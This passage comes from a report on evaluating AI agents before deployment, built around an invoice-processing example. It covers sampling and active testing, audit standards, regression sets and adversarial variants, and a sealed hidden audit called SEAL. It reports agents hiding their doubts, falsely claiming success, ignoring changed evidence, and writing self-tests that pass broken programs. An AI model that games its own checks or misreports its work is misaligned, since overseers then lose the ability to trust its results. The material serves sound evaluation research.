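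Now suppose the agent's confidence is wrong, or the agent has learned to hide its doubts, and it labels 100 of the hard invoices "sure". The groups then contain 900 and 100 invoices, and the weights become 18 and 2. The estimate still averages 87.6%, because the evaluator also samples the "sure" group and weights those results. Its typical error rises to 3.4 points, slightly worse than if the evaluator had ignored the labels. Mislabelling therefore makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it in the agent's favour.

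This protection disappears if the evaluator stops checking "sure" invoices altogether. In the original example, 24 of the 124 errors are in that group, and no weight can recover them because the weight would be one divided by zero. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI judges that check clinical notes. It cites a study in which judges could barely tell an intact note from one with a fact removed. A judge can't refer an error to a doctor if it doesn't recognise the error, so the paper calls for random review of the notes the judge passed, and for separate analysis of any sample deliberately chosen for high risk.

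*Active testing* extends the method by updating the probabilities after each result. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, used it to estimate the error of image classifiers when labels are expensive. A second model, the surrogate, predicts where the classifier is likely to be wrong, and the evaluator draws the next image with a probability that rises with the predicted error. For a budget of $M$ labels from $N$ images, the $m$-th result gets the weight

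$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the evaluator drew that image from those left. If every remaining image has the same chance, $q_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$, every weight is 1, and the estimate is an ordinary average. Kossen and colleagues gave every image a minimum probability so that no single weight could become enormous.

On the simpler image sets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as a plain random draw for the same precision, and on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, about half as many. But when the tested model was a standard neural network trained on only 250 clothing images, using its own uncertainty to guide the draw gave less precise estimates than plain random draws. Using a different type of model, a random forest, to guide the draw gave the best results for that network. Kossen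 and colleagues advise against relying on the tested model's own confidence unless there is good reason to trust it.

Unlike the computerised adaptive tests of the previous section, the weighted estimate needs no model of difficulty and ability, only known probabilities.

Automated predictions can also help through prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample to measure and correct their bias. Suppose an automated checker passes 930 of the 1,000 invoices. In a random sample of 100, it passes 93, but a clerk finds that only 88 are right. The checker's pass rate is five points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 88%. Kawano and colleagues warn that this method does not repair a badly chosen sample, because the measured bias would itself be wrong. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines such predictions with steered draws.

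The exact bound from the last section does not apply to a weighted total. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* provides confidence intervals, but they are large-sample approximations. With only two groups, the evaluator can instead calculate an exact bound for each group and combine the two.

### Sampling in financial audits

Auditors have long had to judge large sets of records kept by the organisation they are examining. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, sets the American rules on sampling in *AS 2315* (1983). IAASA sets the Irish rules in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). Both standards make the auditor, rather than the audited firm, responsible for selecting the items and require that every item in the population have a chance of selection.

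The standards also ordinarily require auditors to count a selected item as a deviation if they can't examine it, perhaps because the firm has lost the paperwork, and no suitable alternative check exists. Otherwise a firm could improve its result by losing documents that would reveal deviations. IAASA allows a replacement when the check does not apply to the selected item, as with a properly cancelled cheque.

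A list can also omit items before the auditor sees it. The PCAOB notes that sampling recorded debts will never reveal unrecorded ones, so the auditor should draw from a source that would include them, such as later payments. For the invoice agent, the list should come from the bank or the suppliers rather than the agent's own log of completed work.

Some audit statistics apply directly to AI evaluation. The PCAOB gives an example in which 60 items with no deviations may be enough to conclude that the true deviation rate is not above 5%, which agrees with the exact minimum of 59. Auditors also use unequal inclusion probabilities. In monetary unit sampling, they draw individual euros instead of invoices, so a €9,000 invoice is 90 times as likely to enter the sample as a €100 one. An evaluator could do the same if large payment errors matter more than small ones, but the result would then describe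 the share of money handled correctly, not the share of invoices.

The precedent gives stronger support for having the auditor select the items than for selecting them at random, because both standards let auditors use judgment instead of known probabilities. IAASA permits "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor follows no structured method, but it warns against avoiding items that are hard to find and rules the method out for statistical sampling. An evaluator who wants to use the binomial bound needs a random draw.

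### Changing work, incomplete lists and cost

The main objection is that a promotion decision depends on how the agent will perform on future work, but a random draw only describes the list it came from. If hard invoices rise from 20% to 35% of the mail, the agent's success rate falls from 87.6% to about 80.6% even though the agent hasn't changed. Kawano and colleagues argue that a random sample keeps a clear meaning when conditions shift, because it estimates a fixed quantity in a fixed population. That is true, but an estimate from last quarter's invoices is still not a forecast of how the agent will do on future ones.

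If the evaluator records the type of each drawn invoice, the company can recalculate the rate when the mix of invoices changes. It can also keep drawing, for instance by sending each arriving invoice to a clerk with a chance of one in 20, and put the agent back under review if the rate drops. Neither measure helps in advance with a kind of invoice that has never arrived before. A self-chosen sample doesn't solve this problem either, and it adds its own selection error.

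Another objection is that good frames are hard to build. A company with an accounts mailbox already has most of its list, but a general-purpose assistant may have no definable population at all. A small gap in the frame changes the result only slightly, but that can be enough to change a decision. If the frame for the 200-invoice test misses 3% of the work and the agent fails every missing invoice, the lower limit falls from 90.5% to 87.8%, below the 90% standard. If nobody can say roughly how much is missing, random sampling can't support a claim about the whole job, and the company can promote the agent only for a class of tasks it can list.

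The cost of sampling depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the size of the population. Fifty-nine clean tasks support the same claim for 10,000 invoices as for a million. Running whole benchmarks is expensive. Kawano and colleagues cite $9,337 for running a single model through HELM, a large benchmark suite. *Evaluating More with Less* reports that running an agent using GPT 5.2 Codex on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $225, or $0.45 per task. At that rate, 299 random tasks would cost about $135. Tasks that an expert has to grade cost much more.

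Hand-designed selection can sometimes give a closer estimate than random draws for the same money. In *Evaluating More with Less*, the best method for estimating success rates sorts tasks into categories by features such as type, source and length, then takes the longest task from each category in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks chosen this way cost $47 and gave an estimate 0.8 points away from the success rate on the full benchmark. With a fifth of the tasks, the method had the lowest median error on five of ten benchmarks. But it doesn't select tasks with known probabilities, so it offers no confidence bound for a new agent, and an agent's developers could work out in advance which tasks will be selected.

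Drawing tasks at random within categories keeps each task's selection probability known and probably retains much of the accuracy of methods fitted to earlier results. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, compared three ways of picking 32 tasks. The average error relative to the full score was 4.42 points for a method fitted to other agents' results, 5.08 for a random draw balanced by difficulty, and 8.08 for a method based on item response theory. Fitted methods also depend on new agents resembling old ones. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison in which no fitted method consistently beat a random subset once the tested model was more accurate than the models used for fitting. A candidate for promotion may well be more accurate than those models, since its developers are trying to improve on earlier versions.

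*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) is more critical of random subsets. It measured how well small subsets of a benchmark reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of agents, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Random subsets did fairly well on average, but the worst case was −0.19 on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, so the paper calls them unusable as a deployment rule. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks never scored below 0.56. This is a good reason to choose tasks that separate agents well when the purpose is to rank them. But a promotion decision usually depends on whether one agent meets a fixed standard, and a set of medium-difficulty tasks does not measure its success rate on the company's work. The result still shows how misleading a single small random draw can be, so the company should calculate the bound before relying on the score.

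## The case for adding edge cases, past failures, adversarial variants and changed environments

A random sample can be large enough to support a success rate and still miss a rare fault. Suppose the invoice agent pays the wrong bank account whenever two suppliers have merged, and 0.1% of invoices come from merged suppliers. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

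$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

So the company misses the fault about three times in four. It would need 2,995 random invoices for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Missing it barely changes the estimated success rate, because the fault lowers the true rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. But a company with 100,000 invoices a year would send about 100 payments to the wrong account.

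An average can also hide failures that the sample contains. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared models that were each trained on tasks of one difficulty level. Models trained on hard tasks also did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy tasks struggled with hard ones. Their average scores were nearly identical, and the difference appeared only when the results were split by difficulty.

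Test designers therefore add tasks that they expect to be difficult, or where mistakes would have serious consequences. Edge cases, past failures, adversarial variants and changed environments each support a different claim, and none of them measures the success rate on the company's usual work.

### Edge cases

An edge case is a task at or near a limit in the written rules. To build a set, the test author goes through the rules before anyone sees the agent's results. For each numerical limit, the author writes one task just below it and one just above it. For each exception, the author writes one task that barely qualifies and one that narrowly fails to.

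| Written rule | Test invoices | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles invoices under €10,000 | €9,999.99 and €10,000.00 | Process the first, pass the second to a clerk |
| Take a 2% discount when paying within ten days | Payment on day 10 and on day 11 | Take the discount, then pay in full |
| Never pay an invoice twice | A repeated invoice number from the same supplier and from a different one | Block the first, pay the second |
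| A credit note reduces the next payment | A credit smaller than the next invoice and one larger | Pay the difference, then pay nothing and carry the rest forward |

The €10,000.00 invoice belongs in the set even though it isn't an eligible task, because the agent has to recognise that it should leave the invoice alone.

A failure shows that the agent breaks a particular rule in a particular situation, while repeated passes show that it can follow the rule there. The overall pass rate means little because it depends on how many tests the author wrote for each rule. Passing 38 of 40 edge cases doesn't mean the agent will succeed on 95% of the tasks the company sends it.

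Fixing the set in advance matters because results influence which cases people write next. An author who has watched the agent fail on credit notes may add ten more, while one who wants the agent promoted may leave them out as unrealistic. Working from written rules limits this freedom, but the edge cases then won't test any rule that nobody wrote down.

### Past failures and regression to the mean

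A set of past failures, which developers call a regression set, contains tasks that the agent has already got wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend such sets for detecting whether known faults have returned. The sets can mislead, mainly through regression to the mean, which is unrelated to their name.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks will fail about 100 of them. If the company reruns those 100 without changing anything, about 90 will pass, because the agent still has a 90% chance on each. Someone who had edited the agent between the two runs would probably credit the edit with fixing those 90 tasks, even if it had no effect. About 90 of the 900 tasks that passed would fail on a rerun, but the company won't see this if it reruns only the failures.

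The effect is weaker when some tasks are harder than others. If $s$ is the chance of success on a task and $E$ is an average over all tasks, the expected share of failures that pass on a rerun is

$$\frac{E[s(1-s)]}{E[1-s]}$$

The invoice agent fails about 124 in 1,000 invoices from its mix of routine and hard ones. About 73 of those failures (59%) would pass on a second attempt. If the agent instead always failed the same 124 invoices, none would pass on a second attempt.

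Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Phantom Gains* by testing a language model twice without training it in between. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems and never solved 25 of them. In a second round of 128 attempts, it solved seven of those 25 at least once. Under a scoring rule from earlier research, this counts as expanding the model's abilities to 28% of the problems it had failed to solve in the first round.

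Making the model always choose its most probable next word doesn't remove the noise. In two such runs of the untrained model on 200 other problems, the second run solved six that the first had failed and failed nine that the first had solved. Much of the variation came from the computer processing many requests together. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to four.

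*Phantom Gains* corrected for this by pooling eleven rounds of results from the untrained model and testing each problem against that baseline. Training on answers from a stronger model still produced real gains, improving results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Three forms of self-training improved results on at most two.

How far scores drop on retesting depends on how much evidence was used to select the tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that retired a task once the agent had solved it in all eight attempts. When the developers gave 900 retired tasks four new attempts each, the average scores were between 0.95 and 0.97. If the earlier successes had been lucky streaks, the averages would have been roughly 0.8 to 0.9, so the agent had mastered most of the retired tasks by then.

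For a promotion decision, the company can handle past failures in four steps.

1. Rerun each failure several times with the unchanged incumbent. A task with a 90% chance of success will fail three more times in a row only once in 1,000 cases. A task with a 5% chance will do so 86% of the time.
2. Take the tasks that remain and run the incumbent on them again. This new run is the baseline, because the runs used for selection contain too many failures.
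3. Add tasks that the incumbent passed, so that the comparison can reveal losses as well as gains. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system for repairing small language models in live use, adds passing cases equal to 30–100% of the number of failures.
4. Test the candidate on fresh sibling tasks, which have the same structure as the failed tasks but different details.

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) applies the principle behind the second step in evaluating ways of choosing test tasks. It selects tasks using past runs and measures the result only on strictly later runs.

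Sibling tasks expose patches that fit only the exact case that failed. If the agent misread one Polish credit note, a sibling would be another Polish credit note with a different supplier and different amounts.

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for such tasks. People wrote 181 rule templates for office work, such as auditing transactions or booking meetings, and a random seed fills in the names, files and numbers. In one experiment, agents worked through a set of tasks on a simulated first day and learned which checkpoints they had missed. On the second day, they faced the same types of task with new details. The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 for an agent using GPT-4o, and from 0.36 to 0.33 for one using DeepSeek-R1. Fu and colleagues found that the agents often failed at different checkpoints on the second day, so the lessons from the first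 didn't apply. Differences between the two days' tasks may also explain some of the fall.

### The failure log

A set of past failures depends on an accurate log, which the agent should not keep because it may not detect its own failures. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of agents that operate computers, includes a collection of difficult cases. In many of them, the agent's closing message reports a success it didn't achieve. The best judge classified 69.7% of this collection correctly, about the same as if it had called every attempt a failure. An automated judge therefore can't be solely responsible for the log either.

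The log should draw on evidence that reaches the company without passing through the agent, such as clerks' corrections, returned payments and supplier complaints. A random check of invoices that nobody complained about will add failures these sources miss. Someone outside the development team should decide what enters the log and keep every entry, including failures the developers consider fixed.

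The definition of a failure also has to stay fixed, because otherwise a team could shorten its list of known failures by rewording an AI judge's instructions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

*Pioneer Agent* takes failures from live records, using an AI judge's verdicts and human overrides where available. Each entry needs a corrected output, and the set must cover at least three kinds of failure. Requiring three kinds prevents one common kind from filling the set, but it also means the set no longer reflects how often each kind occurs.

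### Variants that keep the meaning

An adversarial variant is a deliberately altered version of a task. The simplest kind changes the wording or layout but not the correct answer. For the invoice agent, the evaluator might reorder the lines, move the total to another corner or replace "amount due" with "balance payable".

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score this kind of robustness as a ratio:

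$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate on altered tasks}}{\text{success rate on original tasks}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose success rate drops from 90% to 81% has a ratio of 0.9, but one that succeeds 40% of the time in both conditions has a perfect 1. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the success rates.

Agents vary between identical runs, so a changed answer after rewording may not be due to the rewording. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation separately by running each task several times, estimating its success rate $\hat p$, and averaging $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over all tasks. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task with a 90% success rate scores 0.64. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also tests repeat runs, rewording and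 tool faults as separate dimensions, but warns that they interact, since an agent that is consistent under ideal conditions may become unreliable when tasks are reworded.

These tests provide evidence only about the particular alterations they include. An agent may handle every paraphrase in the set and still fail on a supplier's new template. A careless paraphrase can also change the task, so that an agent is marked down for answering the changed version correctly.

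### Variants that change the answer

An agent that gives the same answer to every version of a task would pass all the tests above, so the evaluator also needs variants with different correct answers. If a supplier bills €480 every month, the agent might report €480 without reading the invoice. Changing the amount on one invoice to €840 would expose this.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, applied this idea to AI scientists, agents that analyse research data and report a conclusion. They started with 193 multiple-choice questions about published studies of individual cells. A single statistic from the supplied data could decide only 22 of them, and the data didn't support the official answer in four of those, which left 18.

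For each question, Zhang and Li built three altered versions of the data. One shuffled the rows and renamed identifiers but left the evidence unchanged. Another removed the evidence, for example by deleting the relevant gene, and a third reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They chose a reference statistic for each question in advance and recalculated it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to remove hidden information from the files, because during development one agent had discovered an edit from a leftover file name.

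Shuffling changed the answers no more often than rerunning the same task did. But the agents often kept their original answer when the evidence for it was gone or pointed to a different answer. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data but still named it as "the only option left", and the official scoring marked that answer correct.

Zhang and Li define *evidence-grounded accuracy* as the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence disappears, and follows the evidence when it is reversed.

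| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy and 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. A company that promoted models on accuracy alone would choose Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6-Sol, the two with the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy. Haiku 4.5 leads on that measure partly because, after the evidence disappeared, it often changed its answer without saying why. When Zhang and Li required an explicit statement that the evidence was missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

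To find out why the agents ignored the data, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about the level of guessing, but their accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could analyse the data, but what they already knew about the genes had probably been overriding it.

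Reasonable distrust of data that contradict established biology does not seem to explain why agents kept the old answer. Most runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict, and the agents followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary. The results still call for caution because the study was small, with 18 hand-edited questions and ten in the renaming test. The multiple-choice format also pushed agents to pick an answer. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit they received after the evidence was removed.

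The answer key has to change with the task. When Zhang and Li kept the original key for tasks with reversed evidence, as a benchmark normally would, runs that followed that evidence scored lower than runs that ignored it nearly nine times out of ten. AI judges given the original key also tended to favor the runs that ignored the evidence.

### Searching for failures

An evaluator can also search actively, altering tasks until the agent fails. The outcome then depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of triggering a fault, 30 attempts have about a 3% chance of finding one, and 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance. Finding no failures is therefore informative after 3,000 attempts but means almost nothing after 30.

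The report on a search should give the number of attempts, the method, the time and computing budget, the stopping rule, and who or what did the searching. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models to filter easy examples out of test sets. Other models scored lower on the remaining examples when the filtering model was stronger.

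If someone searches for invoices that expose an agent's weak spots and collects 40, of which the agent fails on 12, the search provides 12 failures to fix and perhaps a new type of invoice to count in the live population. The 30% failure rate doesn't apply to any larger group of invoices, because nobody knows the chance that a given invoice would enter the collection. The rate can rise because the agent got worse or because the searcher got better at finding failures.

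### Changed environments

An agent can also fail because its environment has changed. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults such as time-outs and error messages, and separately make harmless changes to the environment, such as reordering data fields, changing the date format or renaming a tool's settings. *ReliabilityBench* includes partial responses and limits on how often the agent may call a service. For the invoice agent, the evaluator could make the order database return half a record and check that the agent doesn't pay based on it.

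These tests can easily add many results but little independent evidence. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) warns against treating several faults injected into one task as independent results. Testing ten invoices with five faults each gives 50 results, but they should be counted as closer to ten independent results than to 50. A deterministic rerun confirms that a result is reproducible but doesn't increase the sample size.

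The same paper requires that comparisons of recovery use the same tasks for every version. One way is to keep only the tasks that every version completes when nothing goes wrong. But those may be few and easier than average, so the evaluator should also report success over the whole set. The agent should run with the instructions it will have in live use, because instructions on when to retry or give up change how it acts.

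Timing and workload matter as well. Fu and colleagues gave agents two to six office tasks at once, with deadlines and interruptions. Gemini-3-Flash completed 50% of tasks in the two-task scenarios and 36% in the six-task ones, while Claude-4-Sonnet showed no clear trend. With only 50 scenarios, about ten per workload, differences of this size are uncertain.

Task order can determine whether a self-improving agent improves. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two methods that let an agent write notes after each task and consult them later. Earlier evaluations usually ran the tasks once, in their standard order. On WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks, that order tends to go from easy to hard. In some parts of the benchmark, an agent without notes passed about 75% of the early tasks and under 40% of the later ones.

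Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times and added two shuffled orders. In the standard order, the better method, ReasoningBank, raised the WebArena success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. In the shuffled orders, the success rate was on average 4.5 points lower with ReasoningBank than with no notes. On a second benchmark, VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank was less sensitive to the order.

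Notes also made results less predictable. The spread between identical runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run rose from 4.4 to 7.8 points. One cause was that early accidents could have lasting effects. When a map website failed to load, an agent estimated a distance with a straight-line formula, which sometimes gave an accepted answer. It saved this method and kept using it. Giving the agents better information when they wrote their notes closed only 31% of the gap.

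A company can't choose the order in which its suppliers send invoices. If the agent that processes them learns as it works, the company should test it on several random orders, with several runs of each, and look at the worst result as well as the average.

### Transfer to harder and different tasks

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far self-improvement carries over as tasks become less familiar. They used six text-based games in which a program generates each task from a chosen difficulty and a random seed. The program created the held-out tasks first, then rejected duplicates among the practice tasks. The researchers ran three self-improvement methods on practice tasks from each game, giving 18 combinations of method and game. Of these methods, ACE maintains a written playbook, AHE rewrites the agent's prompt, tools and control code, and HyperAgents edits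 its code repository.

| Test tasks | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| The same tasks again | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game needing a similar skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game needing a different skill | 5 of 8 (HyperAgents only) |

A promotion based only on new tasks of the practised kind would have looked safe almost every time, but on a different game it would have been right about half the time. Harder tasks could also change the ranking of the methods. In the game Farm, HyperAgents scored higher than AHE on new tasks of normal difficulty (1.179 against 1.080) but lower on harder ones (0.942 against 1.069).

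The counts make the results look more precise than they are. Some changes were small, such as a fall from 0.100 to 0.085, and two of the games had only five fixed evaluation tasks each. Varying the practice tasks had a clearer effect. In the game Combat, HyperAgents scored 1.433 on new tasks after practising on varied ones, but 0.772 after practising repeatedly on one task.

A test in a changed environment supports a claim only about that change. The result doesn't predict the agent's success rate in live use unless the company knows how often such changes occur. An artificial environment can also make the task impossible, or be so odd that the agent recognises it as a test.

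### Bias from the people who design the tests

One objection to hand-picked tests is that they replace the agent's influence over the tasks with the designer's. Designers write tests for the failures they can imagine. They may also unintentionally favour one version of a system, because a test set built around one model's weaknesses is especially hard for that model. Phang and colleagues saw this in two datasets that people had built by looking for questions a particular model would get wrong. Every model scored lower on these datasets, but the drop was disproportionately large for the model used to build them.

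*MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that check medical reasoning, contains a hard subset of 700 items. One condition for inclusion was that GPT-4o-mini had failed the original question in all eight attempts. Eight of nine leading models scored lower on the subset than on the full test, but the average drop across all nine was only 1.5 points. *MedPRMBench* therefore describes the subset as a "model-dependent stress test" rather than a uniformly harder set.

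This matters for promotion because the past failures in a company's log are usually the incumbent's. A candidate with the same overall success rate but different weaknesses will do better on them. The company would then replace the incumbent with a system that is no better, even if it used repeat runs to remove regression to the mean. To compare the two fairly, it should collect failures from both in the same way, or use tasks chosen without reference to either.

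The objection is much weaker when the question is whether a fault exists, since a bug is real no matter who wrote the test. Designers can also reduce their influence by fixing the tests and pass rules before seeing results, drawing individual tasks at random from templates, and having several people or models search for failures. A hard test can then block a promotion without contributing to the estimated success rate, which has to come from the random sample. None of this helps find faults that no designer has imagined. The random sample may include one, but if the fault affects 0.1% of invoices, a sample of 300 will miss it about three times in four.

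## How far self-chosen evidence overstates performance

To measure how much a self-chosen record overstates performance, evaluators need a second set of results that the system had no part in choosing. Without it, they cannot calculate the correlation in the bias formula. Few studies have collected both sets, and the most direct ones are laboratory experiments in which agents wrote their own tests or chose their own benchmarks. More evidence exists about developers, who often decide which of their models' scores to publish.

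### Ten rounds of self-written tests

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues reported the experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents spent ten rounds rewriting both a game-playing program and its tests. It covered seven language models and five Atari games, and each run began with a weak program. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests passed. The hidden evaluation score was the final program's average points over 30 complete games.

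All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's self-score was 1.00 in every game. Its Breakout program averaged 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. Its Pong program lost 21–0, and its Seaquest program scored 0, compared with 68.4 for random play.

The 15 failures were less varied than the count suggests. Six were Pong programs that lost 21–0, barely worse than random play, which scores −20.7. Another four came from Qwen3.6-Plus, which scored below random play in all five games.

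Subtracting game points from the share of tests passed also doesn't measure overstatement, because that share is not a forecast of points. The experiment does show that the self-score stopped distinguishing good programs from bad ones. In Breakout, programs by Kimi-K2.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro both had self-scores of 1.00, but one averaged 5.4 points and the other 19.1.

Some agents never found a useful strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate on tests the model had written itself stayed near 100%.

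The hidden evaluation also changed the games, for example by using "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of the one the program chose. A program could lose points because of these changes even if the agent had written excellent tests of the normal game. The gap therefore reflects both the self-written tests and the changed conditions. Running every final program on hidden games with and without the changes would separate the two effects.

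### The sealed check

Guo and colleagues compared six ways of handling the agent's edits.

| Condition | Treatment of a proposed edit |
|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing outside the agent's own process blocks it |
| Stricter tests only | The agent may strengthen its tests but not weaken them |
| Trivial baseline | The program must beat a trivial program in a check the agent wrote |
| Self-test gate | The agent's own tests decide, and a rejected edit brings back the last accepted version |
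| SEAL | A hidden audit compares the new program with the last accepted one |
| SEAL with scores shown | The same audit decides, but the agent sees its scores |

SEAL stands for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The audit plays both programs on hidden games and computes an average score for each, without using a person or a language model as judge. If the incumbent scores $b$ and the candidate scores $c$, SEAL accepts the candidate when

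$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a drop it tolerates. With a tolerance of 5%, a candidate needs at least 19 points to replace an incumbent with 20. This rule blocks large losses, but small ones can add up. Ten accepted edits that each lose 5% would leave about 60% of the original score.

The design has four conditions:

- The operator fixes the audit's games and their dynamics, so the agent cannot choose easy ones.
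- The agent cannot see the games, the dynamics or the scores, so it cannot adapt to them.
- The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the edit, which keeps the score from becoming a target.
- A rejected program and its tests do not carry over into the next round.

The case for adding outside evidence rests on the inequality introduced earlier, $\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$. Its proof is short. Any gate amounts to a set $R$ of evidence that leads to rejection. Let $P_+(R)$ be the chance of seeing such evidence when an edit is harmless, and $P_-(R)$ the chance when it is harmful. The gate wrongly rejects with probability $\alpha = P_+(R)$ and wrongly accepts with probability $\beta = 1 - P_-(R)$. Adding them gives

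$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big[P_-(R) - P_+(R)\big]$$

The bracket cannot exceed $\mathrm{TV}$, because $\mathrm{TV}$ is by definition the largest such difference for any set of evidence.

Suppose harmless edits always pass the agent's tests and harmful ones pass 95% of the time. If the gate uses only the pass/fail results, the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between the results for harmless and harmful edits is 0.05. Rejecting every edit that fails still lets through 95% of the harmful ones, while rejecting everything blocks all the harmless ones. No rule can bring the sum of the two error rates, the share of harmful edits accepted and the share of harmless edits rejected, below 0.95. A hidden audit also helps only if its scores differ between harmless and harmful edits.

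### Results on Breakout

The table gives the average points in the hidden evaluation over three runs, plus or minus half the range.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Trivial baseline | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
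| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL had a higher average than no protection for all six models. Requiring stricter tests or a win over a trivial program left four of the six worse off than with no protection. An agent can add demanding tests of situations that rarely occur, and it can beat a trivial program while losing skills it already had.

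Showing the agent the audit scores lowered the average across models from 21.5 to 15.4. More than half of that drop comes from Doubao, whose scores in three SEAL runs spanned 52 points and overlapped with its scores under the other condition. Without Doubao, the averages are 18.8 and 15.9. The drop fits the idea that agents optimize for a score they can see, but three runs per model are too few to establish it.

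The conditions also differed in how many edits the agents proposed, and more attempts alone could produce a better program. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on four models with equal numbers of proposals. The final programs averaged 7.7 points with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The self-test gate thus achieved about 80% of SEAL's gain over no protection. With DeepSeek, it scored slightly higher than SEAL, at 16.4 against 16.2.

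Most of the benefit in that comparison therefore came from being able to return to an earlier version. Programs finished 6.9 points below their best without protection, 0.5 points below with the self-test gate, and 0.4 points below with SEAL. The hidden audit itself added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance with four models. In the main table, the difference between SEAL and the self-test gate averages 12 points over the five models that completed both.

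On three other games, SEAL did better than no protection in nine of 12 comparisons and tied in two. One of the nine is doubtful. GPT-5.5 scored 801 with SEAL in Ms. Pac-Man, but the paper gives its unprotected score as 879 in one place and 779 in another. The audit can also pick the wrong program. In a longer Breakout run, it accepted a version whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its score in the hidden evaluation had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. It rejected all 19 later proposals.

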